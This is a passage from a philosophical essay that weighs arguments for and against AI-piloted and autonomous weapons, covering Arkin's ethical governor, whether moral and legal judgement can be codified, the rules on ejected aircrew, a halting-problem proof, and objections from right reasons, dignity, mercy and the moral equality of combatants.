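The study was not a randomised trial, and the training may have taught some soldiers which answers their leaders wanted. But the later group had seen more combat in several respects, which should have made its conduct worse. One common form of misconduct fell by more than half after a session of about an hour that used no new equipment. This is hard to reconcile with Arkin's view that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war even when trained.

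The researchers also found that intense combat was the strongest predictor of mistreatment, and that post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they took combat exposure into account. This supports Arkin's claim that the problem comes at least partly from what combat does to ordinary soldiers, so an army could not solve it just by screening out a few damaged individuals.

A trained pilot is the more relevant comparison for an AI pilot. Pilots go through long selection and training, often attack targets that others have already checked, and seldom face the kind of encounter covered in the Iraq surveys. They also make lethal mistakes, as the F-15 pilots did over Iraq in 1994 and a Kuwaiti pilot apparently did in 2026. In both cases the mistake was misidentifying aircraft, so software would have to identify aircraft more accurately, not just stay calm, to do better. No published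 trial has compared the errors of pilots and an ethical governor on the same scenes. Arkin called his laboratory's work "baby-steps" and did not claim that any system was ready for the field.

Software can also repeat one error across a whole fleet, while a frightened pilot makes a mistake in a single aircraft. If the US Air Force put the same flawed recognition software into 500 collaborative combat aircraft, all of them could make the same mistake on the same morning. Software might therefore cause a worse disaster than pilots would, even with a lower average error rate, and comparing averages would not reveal this. But engineers can correct the whole fleet once they find the fault, whereas nobody can correct every pilot at once.

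Arkin's case is hardest to make against a human pilot who has the same software as an aid. The governor is an add-on module that can only block or adjust an attack, and its logic doesn't depend on a machine having chosen the attack. The same check could warn a human pilot that a hospital lies within the blast radius, or refuse to release the weapon. Better sensors and faster combination of data could also help a person, as Lockheed Martin tried to do when it tested identification software on the F-35. Even in the Vincennes case, a system that warned the crew that their reports contradicted the recorded altitude might have saved the airliner while leaving the decision with the captain.

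A pilot aided by software has weaknesses too. People can defer to a machine's output when it is presented with confidence, or ignore a correct warning, and some will switch off a system that interferes with their work. A trial might show that software alone does better than a person aided by software, at least in certain tasks. But Arkin's evidence cannot show this, because it compares possible future machines with today's unaided people.

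In the remaining situations, no person can take part in time. Omand's example is a British or French warship that has seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. The alternative to AI there is a simpler automatic weapon or no defence, so the misconduct of tired and angry soldiers is barely relevant to the choice.

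## The case that combat judgement cannot be reduced to rules

Arkin's governor and Omand's weights both require someone to write down before the mission what will count as a good decision during it. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can, because they think moral judgement is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules, however long, gives the right answer in every case without judgement from whoever applies it. If they are right, a machine that had perfect sensors and always followed its rules would still sometimes make terrible decisions, because its rules would not cover the situation or would give the wrong answer.

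### Virtue without a rulebook

The best-known modern statement of this view is John McDowell's paper *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell takes from Aristotle the idea that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He thinks a kind person relies on something closer to trained perception than a list of principles. Such a person notices that a joke would hurt someone and sees that this matters more than the fun. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), quotes McDowell's conclusion that if anyone tried to codify such an outlook, cases "would inevitably turn up" in which applying the code mechanically would seem wrong.

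McDowell argues that a kind person's choices can follow no hidden code and still not be arbitrary. He uses an example from Wittgenstein in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, then 1004, 1008, sincerely believing that this is the same procedure. The pupil could misunderstand any further instruction too. So even in arithmetic, people depend on a shared sense of what counts as continuing in the same way, which no rule can supply.

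The example of adding 2 does little to show what machines cannot do, since computers can do it easily. Software can reproduce the results of a human skill without having whatever underlies that skill in people. McDowell's case against codes therefore depends on his other claim, that morality has no complete formula to reproduce.

Moral particularism, whose best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy, goes further and holds that moral judgement does not need general principles at all. Dancy argues that a consideration that favours an act in one case can count against it in another. For example, a pilot normally has reason to give covering fire if it would help soldiers on their own side. But if those soldiers are massacring a village, the fact that it would help them is a reason not to fire. At My Lai in March 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and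 Vietnamese villagers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they shot at the villagers.

Particularism is disputed. A defender of principles can say that Thompson followed a rule against killing unarmed villagers, which outranks the rule about supporting one's own side. W. D. Ross's ethics has this kind of structure, with several duties that keep their force even when another duty outweighs them. But Ross had no formula for deciding which duty takes priority and left that to judgement. John Stuart Mill, who believed in a single supreme principle, also thought that practical rules of conduct always need exceptions. The claim that applying principles takes judgement therefore has much wider support than Dancy's claim that morality can do without principles, and it is a problem for a coded governor on its own.

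### Open texture

Legal rules have a similar problem, which H. L. A. Hart called open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a family car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought lawmakers could never remove all such doubts through better drafting. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and until an unforeseen case comes up, they have not decided what they want done about it. The people who banned vehicles had probably never weighed a child's enjoyment of a toy car against the quiet of the park.

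Hart thought rules still decide most cases, because most fall within the settled core of a word's meaning. Only cases at the edge require a fresh choice, and war produces many of them. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who warned in August 2026 that a combatant may surrender or be wounded, that civilians may enter the area, and that a weapon may meet a situation nobody anticipated.

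*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) gives the example of Article 57(4) of the First Additional Protocol, which requires each side in a war at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on how "reasonable" is read, this duty can be strict or almost empty. The word also gets much of its meaning from the norms of the community that uses it, so a programmer cannot simply look it up.

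Schieman, who is at the US Military Academy, describes two further difficulties. Some legal rules are nearly as concrete as computer commands and others are very abstract, and anyone following the law has to use both kinds together. They also have to keep each decision consistent with past cases, and sometimes revise their understanding of a rule because of a case. Schieman thinks these problems may be solvable, since humans manage them, but he argues that people underestimate how much they are doing when they follow a rule.

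### No common unit for "excessive"

The hardest word to code is probably "excessive", in the proportionality rule. Suppose that H stands for the expected civilian harm from an attack and A for the expected military advantage. A programmer would like a test of this form:

the attack is unlawful if H > k × A

Here k is the amount of civilian harm (H) that one unit of military advantage (A) can justify. The treaty gives no value for k, and A has no unit. Destroying a missile launcher and delaying an armoured column by six hours are both military advantages, but nobody has a scale for comparing them. H also combines different kinds of harm, because the rule covers injuries and damage to homes as well as deaths. Even with agreed units, a fixed k would be questionable, since a small gain may not justify any civilian deaths.

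In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It noted that the proportionality test often compares unlike quantities and values, and that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh them differently. It proposed using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", a standard that identifies whose judgement counts but doesn't give a programmer a formula to implement.

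People can still make some comparisons without a common unit. Killing a hundred civilians to destroy one broken lorry is clearly excessive, and software could block such attacks by rule. Militaries also set numerical limits. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than fifty such strikes, and he approved them all. The limit determined who had to approve a strike, but he still had to judge whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive.

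### An enemy pilot ejects

The rules on ejected aircrew are much more specific, so they are a fairer test of whether a code could work. Article 42 of the First Additional Protocol protects aircrew during their descent and, if they land on enemy-held ground, gives them a chance to surrender unless they are plainly engaged in a hostile act. These protections do not cover airborne troops.

Suppose an AI pilot has set an enemy fighter on fire and its one occupant is descending by parachute. The AI pilot may not attack him, even if the wind is carrying him back to his own lines, where he could be flying again the next day. The ban on attacks during the descent has no exception for that. Software that could recognise the scene could apply the rule.

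Suppose the burning aircraft is a transport with a crew of five and forty paratroopers, and everyone jumps. The article protects the crew but, read literally, not the paratroopers, although they too are jumping to save their lives.

The single fighter pilot in the earlier example has now landed on ground that the AI pilot's side controls. He must have an opportunity to surrender, but the article does not specify how long it should last or how he could surrender to a jet that passes at several hundred miles an hour and cannot take prisoners. A Case Matrix Network digest of evidence for war crimes cases lists laying down arms and raising hands among the signs that someone intends to surrender. But a man alone in a field with a pistol in his holster may not realise that anyone is waiting for him to do either.

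Suppose a pilot who has parachuted to the ground unclips his harness and runs for a wood. Running away is not obviously a hostile act, but he has not surrendered. If he has had a real chance to surrender and is trying to rejoin his own forces, he is again a combatant whom the other side may attack. Whether he had that chance depends partly on what he saw and understood.

The downed airman crouches at the edge of the wood and speaks into a radio. He may be telling rescuers where he is, or giving his side the coordinates of a missile battery he noticed on the way down so that they can strike it. The article removes his protection only if a hostile act is apparent. The aircraft's camera shows a man with a radio in either case, and he might be doing both in the same call.

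Then three farmers with rifles walk towards him, and he draws his pistol. He is resisting capture if they are militia members who have come to capture him, but defending himself against murder if they are civilians who mean to kill him. Even with perfect information about the farmers, it would be unclear whether that kind of self-defence counts as a "hostile act". If this happens between the front lines, on ground that neither side firmly holds, it is also unclear whether the duty to offer surrender applies.

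A programmer could write extra rules for all of this, such as a minimum waiting time or a list of permitted radio behaviour. Each extra rule would have its own doubtful cases, as Hart and McDowell would expect. But a much shorter code might be good enough. An air force could order its AI pilots never to attack a lone person who has ejected, whether that person is still in the air or on the ground. This order is stricter than the law and needs little interpretation. It would usually give up little military advantage, because one airman with a pistol is seldom much of a threat.

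The harm would be serious if the man with the radio were directing missiles, and the air force would have to decide beforehand whether to accept that risk. It would also need a separate rule for the paratroopers. The ejection case is therefore good evidence that a code cannot reproduce every distinction in the law, but weak evidence that no code is fit to use.

### From uncodifiable morality to a case against the weapons

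Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned these doubts into an argument about weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They wanted an objection that better engineering could never remove. Danaher sets out their argument like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
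3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But it counts against using the weapons only if we also accept that whoever decides to kill in war must be capable of moral judgement. Purves and his co-authors take that premise from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight.

They mainly argue that morality cannot be codified, citing McDowell, Dancy and others. They leave open what moral judgement requires, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. Their argument needs only that a computer cannot have whatever is required.

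They say much less in defence of the premise about machines. They rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers work from discrete instructions and so cannot capture the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. Danaher replies that a programmer need not spell out moral principles, because software can infer patterns from examples and a future computer might copy the workings of a human brain.

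His reply shows that "codifiable" is ambiguous. McDowell denies that anyone can state a complete set of moral principles. A computer needs only a procedure that produces the right outputs, and that procedure might consist of billions of numbers that do not correspond to any principle. Phones, for example, recognise faces, though nobody can write down complete rules for doing so. The premise about morality is plausible if "codifiable" means that people could state the principles, but the premise about machines is true only if it means that some procedure exists. The argument therefore fails as it stands. It remains uncertain whether training can produce such a procedure for combat, but this argument cannot rule it out.

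Purves and his co-authors accept that they may be wrong about morality or about machines, but say that if they are right, their claims hold for every future machine. Danaher broadly agrees, but thinks the claims are too uncertain to persuade everyone to reject the weapons. Purves and his co-authors describe a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but do not ask for an absolute ban. The reason could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

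Jenkins now thinks that campaigners for a ban "have basically lost that race", he told the Los Angeles Times (*U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots*, 2026). The article described a Russian drone that killed three civilians in south-eastern Ukraine in July 2026. Human operators had sent it to a particular petrol station, but its software had apparently selected the final target. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the drone had no antenna for human piloting and carried a computer with pre-trained target categories. Matching a scene to a category is very different from what McDowell means by moral perception. However, the article does not establish whether the drone misclassified the scene or hit the kind of object its makers intended.

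### What a theorem about programs can prove

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) tries to prove mathematically that machines cannot always act morally. It uses four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will hit people unless somebody intervenes. Neither people nor machines can solve three of the versions. In one, every option harms someone. In the other two, the right choice depends on whether a villain will change her mind, or on rust that nobody knows about.

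The remaining version has a right answer, and the robot has all the information it needs to work it out. An engineer suspected of sabotage has written the software that controls a railway switch, and she hands over the source code. The robot should release her if the software would never send a train towards workers on a closed track, and keep her in custody if any input would make it do so.

The proof that no robot can always get this right begins with the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops on that input or runs forever. If such a checker existed, somebody could use it to build a program that did the opposite of whatever the checker predicted about it.

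Englert and colleagues then show that a perfect inspector of railway software could solve the halting problem. Take any B and y, and write switch software A that works as follows. When A receives an input of length n, it simulates the first n steps of B running on y. If B stops within those steps, A executes a line i that sends the train towards the workers. If B does not, A stops without doing harm. As a result,

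some input makes A execute line i if and only if B eventually stops on y

A robot that could always tell whether switch software was safe could also always tell whether program B stops, which Turing proved impossible. The switch software, A, finishes within c × n + c steps for some constant c, so the result holds even for fast software that never gets stuck in a loop. In the military version, drones land on suspect convoys, inspect the autopilot software, and must use deadly force only if it is malicious.

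The proof shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program, over inputs of unlimited length. A real weapon has limited memory and accepts inputs of limited size. If no input is longer than N bits, there are 2^(N+1) − 1 possible inputs, and an inspector could in principle run A on each of them. In practice there would be far too many, since the possible inputs of up to 40 bytes outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

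Engineers get around this by writing critical software so that they can prove it safe without trying every input. Englert and colleagues recommend that producers do the same and supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. An inspector can then reject any software that comes without a proof. This would exclude some harmless programs, but it does not require solving the halting problem. Englert and colleagues also acknowledge that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and they do not claim that a human inspector would do better. They worry that a government might misuse their theorem to excuse a war crime as provably unavoidable.

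The theorem also has little to do with whether combat judgement can be reduced to rules. In the railway case the moral rule is complete and clear, but the robot cannot always establish the relevant fact about a program. With the ejected pilot and the armed farmers, people might disagree about what the rule requires even if they knew every fact.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers which machines count as moral. In a remark closer to McDowell's concerns, it says that no machine would qualify if every human being had a say in the definition, because people's moral views conflict too much. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same conflict among ethical theories. On one theory a rescue robot should go where it can save the most lives, while on another it should give each person an equal chance of rescue,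 however small their group. A programmer therefore has several incompatible codes and no agreed way to choose between them.

### A mistake that every report supported

Ray Ramos argues from experience that machines lack judgement. In August 2009 he was leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

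Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, concludes that people should keep the decision to kill. He argues that a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers infer which from context and social cues. Software, he says, compares pixels with statistical patterns, which he does not consider judgement.

Ramos's own error gives this claim little support. He was an experienced commander exercising judgement that day, and he still made the mistake. A machine with the same reports would probably have fired too. He may have needed a check on where the other Rangers were, which a rule can require and software can do quickly. He accepts that AI systems that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His experience is therefore a better argument for giving commanders such systems than for the claim that only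 people can judge.

It's also a mistake to judge a decision by the mechanism that produced it. Software does compare patterns, but testing is needed to find out whether it can tell a child at play from a child planting a bomb. Ramos may well be right that software would do badly in a ruined street full of civilians and disguised fighters, but one friendly-fire incident cannot show that.

He limits his argument to close combat on the ground. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, and says sensors can easily tell objects apart in the sky. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 and the Kuwaiti forces in 2026 misidentified aircraft, but better identification could have prevented those errors without any advance in moral judgement. The problem of reducing judgement to rules matters less in a long-range fight between aircraft than when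 a pilot has to decide about a block of flats or a man with a radio.

### Imperfect rules and imperfect people

Pilots also follow rules, such as checklists, minimum heights and identification requirements, partly because air forces have learned not to rely on judgement under pressure. A pilot who has not met an identification requirement may not fire, however sure they feel. But rules of engagement contain terms such as "hostile intent", which pilots have to interpret. The practical question is therefore how much of a pilot's work a machine could do with the rules alone.

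*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the claim that machines can never comply with the law of armed conflict because they lack human understanding. *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) argues that the values behind the rule of law favour automation. In another paper, MacIntosh says we have to take people "biases and all", whereas we could build robots to apply the law without bias. Consistency is an advantage, but somebody still has to decide what "excessive" means before a machine can apply the term consistently.

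In Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, the philosopher Don Howard uses the example of an American gunship that attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. He says that a drone built on Arkin's model "simply would not have fired at the hospital". This is too confident. The hospital was on the American list of protected sites, but the crew had taken off early without the list loaded and believed they were attacking a different building. A drone built this way would probably have held its fire if it had the list, but without it would have lacked the same information as the crew. Even so, the rule needed to save those patients was very simple and required no subtle moral perception.

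Danaher uses invented numbers to illustrate how a machine without moral judgement could attack fewer wrong targets than a soldier who has it. In his example, the soldier is slow and makes factual mistakes, and so picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while the machine does so only 5 per cent of the time. Purves and his co-authors accept that machines may make fewer mistakes about facts and in carrying out decisions. They concede that this objection has some force, and fall back on a separate argument that soldiers must act for the right reasons.

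If the error rates were real, it would be hard to defend the 150 extra wrong attacks on the grounds that a person with moral judgement made them. But nobody has measured such rates, and they would vary with the type of case. A machine might be much better than a pilot at checking a list of hospitals and much worse at recognising a surrender, so an average across all attacks could hide a serious weakness.

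A military could respond by letting the machine act only in cases that its rules clearly cover, and having it hold fire or ask a person in the rest. The machine would then have to recognise when a case is unusual. Arkin's governor can detect low certainty about a target's identity because its designers gave it a number for that, but it has no such number for situations they never considered. In the field with the farmers, it might correctly identify the enemy pilot, detect a drawn pistol, match this to a coded definition of a hostile act, and register no uncertainty.

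## The case that a machine's correct decision would still be wrong

Suppose engineers overcame all of these difficulties, and an AI pilot always reached the verdict a good pilot would reach. It would leave the man with the radio alone, and it would shoot down an enemy fighter only when a conscientious person in the same position would. Several philosophers think something would still be wrong when it killed the fighter's pilot. They object to a machine making the choice at all, so more accurate software would not resolve their objection. But armies already use artillery, missiles and bombs that kill people whom nobody on the firing side has seen. Each of these philosophers therefore has to identify something wrong with the AI pilot that is not also wrong with those weapons, or else condemn those weapons too.

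### Lawful killing for a bad reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make another argument that is separate from their claim that morality cannot be codified. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he joins the army and kills many of the invading soldiers. His country has a just cause, he attacks only combatants, and he causes no excessive harm. Even so, most people would find something wrong with what he does, because he is only using the war as an excuse to kill people of that group.

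Their other example is closer to a machine, which hates nobody. A sociopath takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he does not see the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it. He enlists, perhaps because he likes following orders, and he fights well and lawfully. Purves and his co-authors conclude, as Dombrovszki (2021) summarises in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that anyone who objects to sending this man to war should object just as much to sending an autonomous weapon. They accept that a few sociopaths will get into any army, but they think a state policy of fighting wars with large numbers of them would be much worse, and they compare a fleet of autonomous weapons to such a policy.

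Both examples rest on the principle that whoever decides to kill in war must do it for the right reasons. A pilot might fire on an approaching aircraft because it is about to bomb a town. On the main philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires mental states, such as a belief that the aircraft is a bomber and a desire to protect the town, and these may require consciousness. Purves and his co-authors think machines have no such states and so cannot kill for the right reasons, even when they kill the right person. A program that printed an excellent justification for every shot would not refute them, because it might do so without anything mattering to it.

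An opponent of this argument can define reasons by their effect on behaviour. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, a useful military robot would have to distinguish combatants from non-combatants as soldiers do, and respond properly when people blamed it. A civilian's presence would then be a reason for the robot, in the sense that it reliably changed what the robot did. Whether that is enough depends on unsettled questions about minds.

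Philosophers also dispute the principle itself. Just war theory has long required states to go to war with the right intention, but Dombrovszki says the traditional theory does not extend this requirement to everything a soldier does in battle. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, point out that Christian writers since Augustine have also cared about the soldier's state of mind. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, contrasts a tradition from Thomas Aquinas, in which the morality of a killing depends on the killer's intentions, with a second tradition. In the second, the killer's reasons matter much less than whether the target has become liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat.

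The racist soldier may support the first tradition less than he seems to, because people may be reacting to the danger he would pose to prisoners. That danger is hard to forget even when the example stipulates that he always obeys the law. An AI pilot that reached the right verdict every time would not pose it. With the danger set aside, people may be judging the soldier's character rather than whether he wronged the people he killed.

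Skerker and colleagues admit that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, argues that this makes the machine preferable to regular troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons. He thinks only ideal soldiers would have an advantage over the machine, and even that might be outweighed if the weapons saved lives. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound.

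The people at risk may care more about being spared than about anyone's motives. Airline passengers would rather meet a machine that recognised their plane as an airliner than a well-meaning pilot who did not. But this favours the machine only if it makes fewer mistakes. If machine and pilot always reached the same verdicts, the machine would spare nobody whom the pilot would have killed. Even a slight preference for human motives might then be enough to favour the pilot, unless keeping the pilot out of danger mattered more.

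The right-reasons argument does not apply to most existing weapons. A pilot who launches a long-range missile at a particular aircraft has chosen the target, for good reasons or bad ones, and an ordinary landmine does not choose anyone. Purves and his co-authors accept the awkward consequence that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to a serious objection that ordinary mines are not, because only the new mine would choose whom to kill. They would weigh that objection against the number of civilians the new mine saved. Most people would probably find it easy to choose the new mine, which suggests that the objection carries little weight.

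Dombrovszki objects that the argument also counts against useful civilian machines. A driverless car may have to choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, and it would not choose for moral reasons either. The comparison is imperfect because a car would rarely face such a choice, whereas an autonomous weapon exists to make decisions about killing. An AI pilot on a rescue mission is a closer comparison. If it had to choose which of two downed crews to reach first, it would be making a life-and-death decision as part of its job, and the right-reasons argument would seem to count against that too.

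### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer who served as UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, focus on how the machine treats its victim. Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that a human should deliberate before taking a life. In later work he argued that a machine that makes this decision treats people as objects. The target becomes an entry in a calculation and cannot appeal to anyone's humanity.

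Asaro draws on the legal idea of due process, which in his view includes a right to "make an appeal to informed human rationality and understanding" (quoted by Skerker and colleagues). He thinks software cannot provide this.

These ideas fit a checkpoint better than long-range air combat. A driver at a checkpoint can shout, raise his hands or point to the children in the back seat, and it may matter to him that a person is there to see it. An enemy pilot sixty kilometres away has no such chance even against a human opponent, who sees only a symbol on a screen. The law also does not entitle an enemy combatant to a hearing before an attack.

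In a 2016 essay on whether autonomous weapons threaten human dignity, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher says he thinks people use the word "dignity" too freely. He would keep it for severe wrongs to individuals, such as degrading them or denying them a minimum of freedom. An autonomous weapon can threaten dignity in this sense, for example by keeping a population in constant terror, but so can a crewed bomber or a remotely piloted drone. Birnbacher doubts that it matters to the victims whether a person or a machine selected them.

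Leveringhaus asks which decision is supposed to violate the victim's dignity. Someone who programs a weapon to attack enemy combatants has already decided that enemy combatants may die. The machine determines only which of them it attacks, and perhaps nobody can find out why it picked one soldier and not the two beside him. But an artillery crew that fires at enemy positions does not know who will die either. Its victim is a combatant who happened to be where the shell landed, and few people would say that the crew violated his dignity.

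Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that an artillery crew understands what a life is worth because its members have their own to lose. Leveringhaus answers with NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, in which pilots flew at 15,000 feet to assigned coordinates, dropped their bombs and went home. He finds it hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. This answer is less convincing than the one about artillery, because a bomber pilot who did not think about the people below could still have done so. But it does show that requiring attackers to actually feel the value of life would rule out much of modern air warfare.

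He also considers whether killing by machine might be cruel in itself, the way using a flamethrower is cruel when a bullet would do. States have agreed to ban blinding lasers, so they evidently think even soldiers deserve protection from some weapons. But a missile does the same thing to a human body whether software or a person launches it. Leveringhaus thinks many accepted ways of killing in war are morally similar to autonomous killing, so either they all threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none do.

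Mines are a less useful comparison for critics of the dignity argument. Nobody decides who will step on an anti-personnel mine, and most states have banned them, so Heyns's supporters could cite the ban as a precedent. However, campaigners against mines relied mainly on evidence that they maim civilians for years after a war, which a machine with perfect judgement would not do. Anti-vehicle mines also kill soldiers whom nobody selected, and they remain legal, although the dignity argument would rule them out too if it requires a person to choose each victim.

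Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, defends the argument that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but he acknowledges that its strongest version depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a commander's weapon, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. He thinks this is still enough to justify a ban. Conventions of respect can matter a great deal. Armies, for example, punish soldiers who mutilate dead enemies, even though the dead feel nothing. But conventions can change, and soldiers who had grown up with autonomous weapons on both sides might not find them insulting.

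### The option not to kill

In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler caught up with an American B-17 bomber struggling home from a raid on Bremen. He could see wounded men through the holes in its side. The crew had not surrendered and might bomb Germany again, so he could lawfully have shot them down. Instead he flew beside the bomber to the sea, saluted and turned back.

Leveringhaus thinks the important difference between human and artificial agency is that a person can refuse to carry out an order to kill, as soldiers often have. People may not know in advance when or where an autonomous weapon will attack, but once it has picked a human target, it will carry out its programming. Nobody can reconsider the attack if no person is present when the weapon fires.

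Leveringhaus argues that an AI pilot's attack on enemy combatants can be objectionable even if they have no right against attack, because rights are not the whole of morality. Pity and mercy can be good reasons not to kill someone, even when killing them would wrong nobody. His argument has an advantage over the dignity argument, because he doesn't have to show that the AI pilot's victim suffered an indignity that an artillery crew's victim did not.

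Leveringhaus concedes that existing weapons have already made it harder to change one's mind, but notes that even a pilot at high altitude has to decide whether to press the button. Character also seems to matter at a distance. Rebera and Wood (2025) say that the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows how much military virtues still matter to ethical decisions. When a person only supervises an automatic weapon, the chance to intervene may be tiny. If so, Leveringhaus says, the weapon is more troubling than people usually assume. His argument therefore counts to some extent against weapons now in service, though it would not justify banning them.

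Mercy also depends on a freedom that people can misuse. Leveringhaus mentions Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission, went on a shooting rampage and was later charged with murdering seventeen civilians. An AI pilot that could not depart from its instructions would neither have spared the B-17 nor done what Bales did. An air force would have to compare how often its people use this freedom to spare someone with how often they use it to commit a crime.

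Programmers could also write some mercy into the software, such as a rule to spare any crippled bomber heading home. Leveringhaus could reply that such a machine is only carrying out different instructions, but that would probably not matter to the bomber's crew. And if a good pilot would have spared them, a machine that always matched a good pilot's verdicts would spare them too. The option not to kill would then have value mainly in cases where good pilots might choose differently and neither choice would be mistaken. It is hard to say what is lost if software makes such a choice, except that no person has shown mercy.

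Leveringhaus allows that a large enough reduction in casualties could justify giving up the chance that an enemy combatant is spared, since sparing one is not a duty. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to deploy the weapons, which seems reasonable while nobody has measured any such reduction.

### What combatants owe one another

Skerker and colleagues try to explain why many people find killing by machine so disturbing. They begin with the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war may attack each other, whichever side has the just cause. This needs explaining because people normally have a right not to be killed. On their account, someone who joins the armed forces gives up part of that right, but only in favour of enemy combatants who follow the rules of war, and gains permission to attack them in exchange. Nobody signs such an agreement,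 but Skerker and colleagues think we can treat soldiers as having accepted it because it lets each side defend its country while sparing both needless suffering.

They then argue that a soldier cannot give up this right in favour of a machine. Only someone who can have duties can hold a permission of this kind. Such a person must see that moral rules differ from the rules of a game, and must know when to hold back for the sake of others. This requires understanding what life is worth, which people learn by pursuing their own plans and knowing that they will die. They say that a machine does not value anything, whereas even a sociopath values his own life.

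An officer cannot pass their own permission to kill on to an AI pilot. A client who lets her accountant see her financial records has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a business negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. An officer who sends an AI pilot to kill breaks the agreement between combatants. A wounded enemy could reasonably resent that, even if a human pilot would have fired at the same moment. Skerker and colleagues say that armies of trained dogs or of children would wrong their enemies in the same way.

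This argument improves on the right-reasons argument because it requires only that the killer be capable of acting for moral reasons. A pilot who fires out of hatred still has that capacity. It also gives a clear reason for treating long-range missiles differently from an AI pilot. An officer on a submarine may never see the people he kills, but he chooses the target and can think about what he is doing.

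Skerker and colleagues consider the objection that any machine must be either a tool or a moral agent. If it is too crude to follow the rules of war, the officer who uses it does the killing. If it can follow them, it must understand the value of life, and soldiers could then give up their right to life. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about crude machines. But they think a sophisticated machine might follow the rules better than people simply because it seldom mistook a camera for a gun or reacted too late, and it could do this without being able to make a moral judgement.

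It remains unclear when a weapon stops being a tool. Suppose an officer orders an AI pilot to shoot down any enemy fighter that crosses a certain line in the next ten minutes. Skerker and colleagues would probably say that the machine targets whoever crosses it. Leveringhaus would say that the officer decided to kill. If the order named a single aircraft, both would presumably say that the officer targeted it. The scope of an order can widen gradually from one aircraft to a whole region, but on this theory the victim's rights must change suddenly at some point along the way.

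Soldiers might also have reason to accept different terms. Skerker and colleagues say the agreement benefits both sides, and both might benefit more if it allowed machines that recognised surrender better than frightened people do. Even if a soldier cannot give up a right to a machine, they could give it up to the enemy officer and allow the officer to use a machine. Skerker and colleagues rule this out because they think the machine's role prevents the officer from counting as the person who targeted the victim, but Leveringhaus disagrees with them on this point.

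Their theory also has an odd consequence for human pilots. They deny that sociopaths who enjoy killing can have the permission to kill. If such a person passed every medical examination and lawfully shot down an enemy fighter, he would still violate the enemy pilot's rights, although nobody could tell this from his actions.

Skerker and colleagues are modest about their conclusion. They set aside the harder case of conscripts, they do not try to convince people who reject the moral equality of combatants, and one of them does not think death by robot is worse than death at the hands of a terrorist. Their argument, like the others, applies only when somebody might die. An AI pilot that shot down an uncrewed aircraft over an empty sea would wrong nobody on any of these accounts, and collaborative combat aircraft may well meet uncrewed opponents.

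### Too little autonomy or too much

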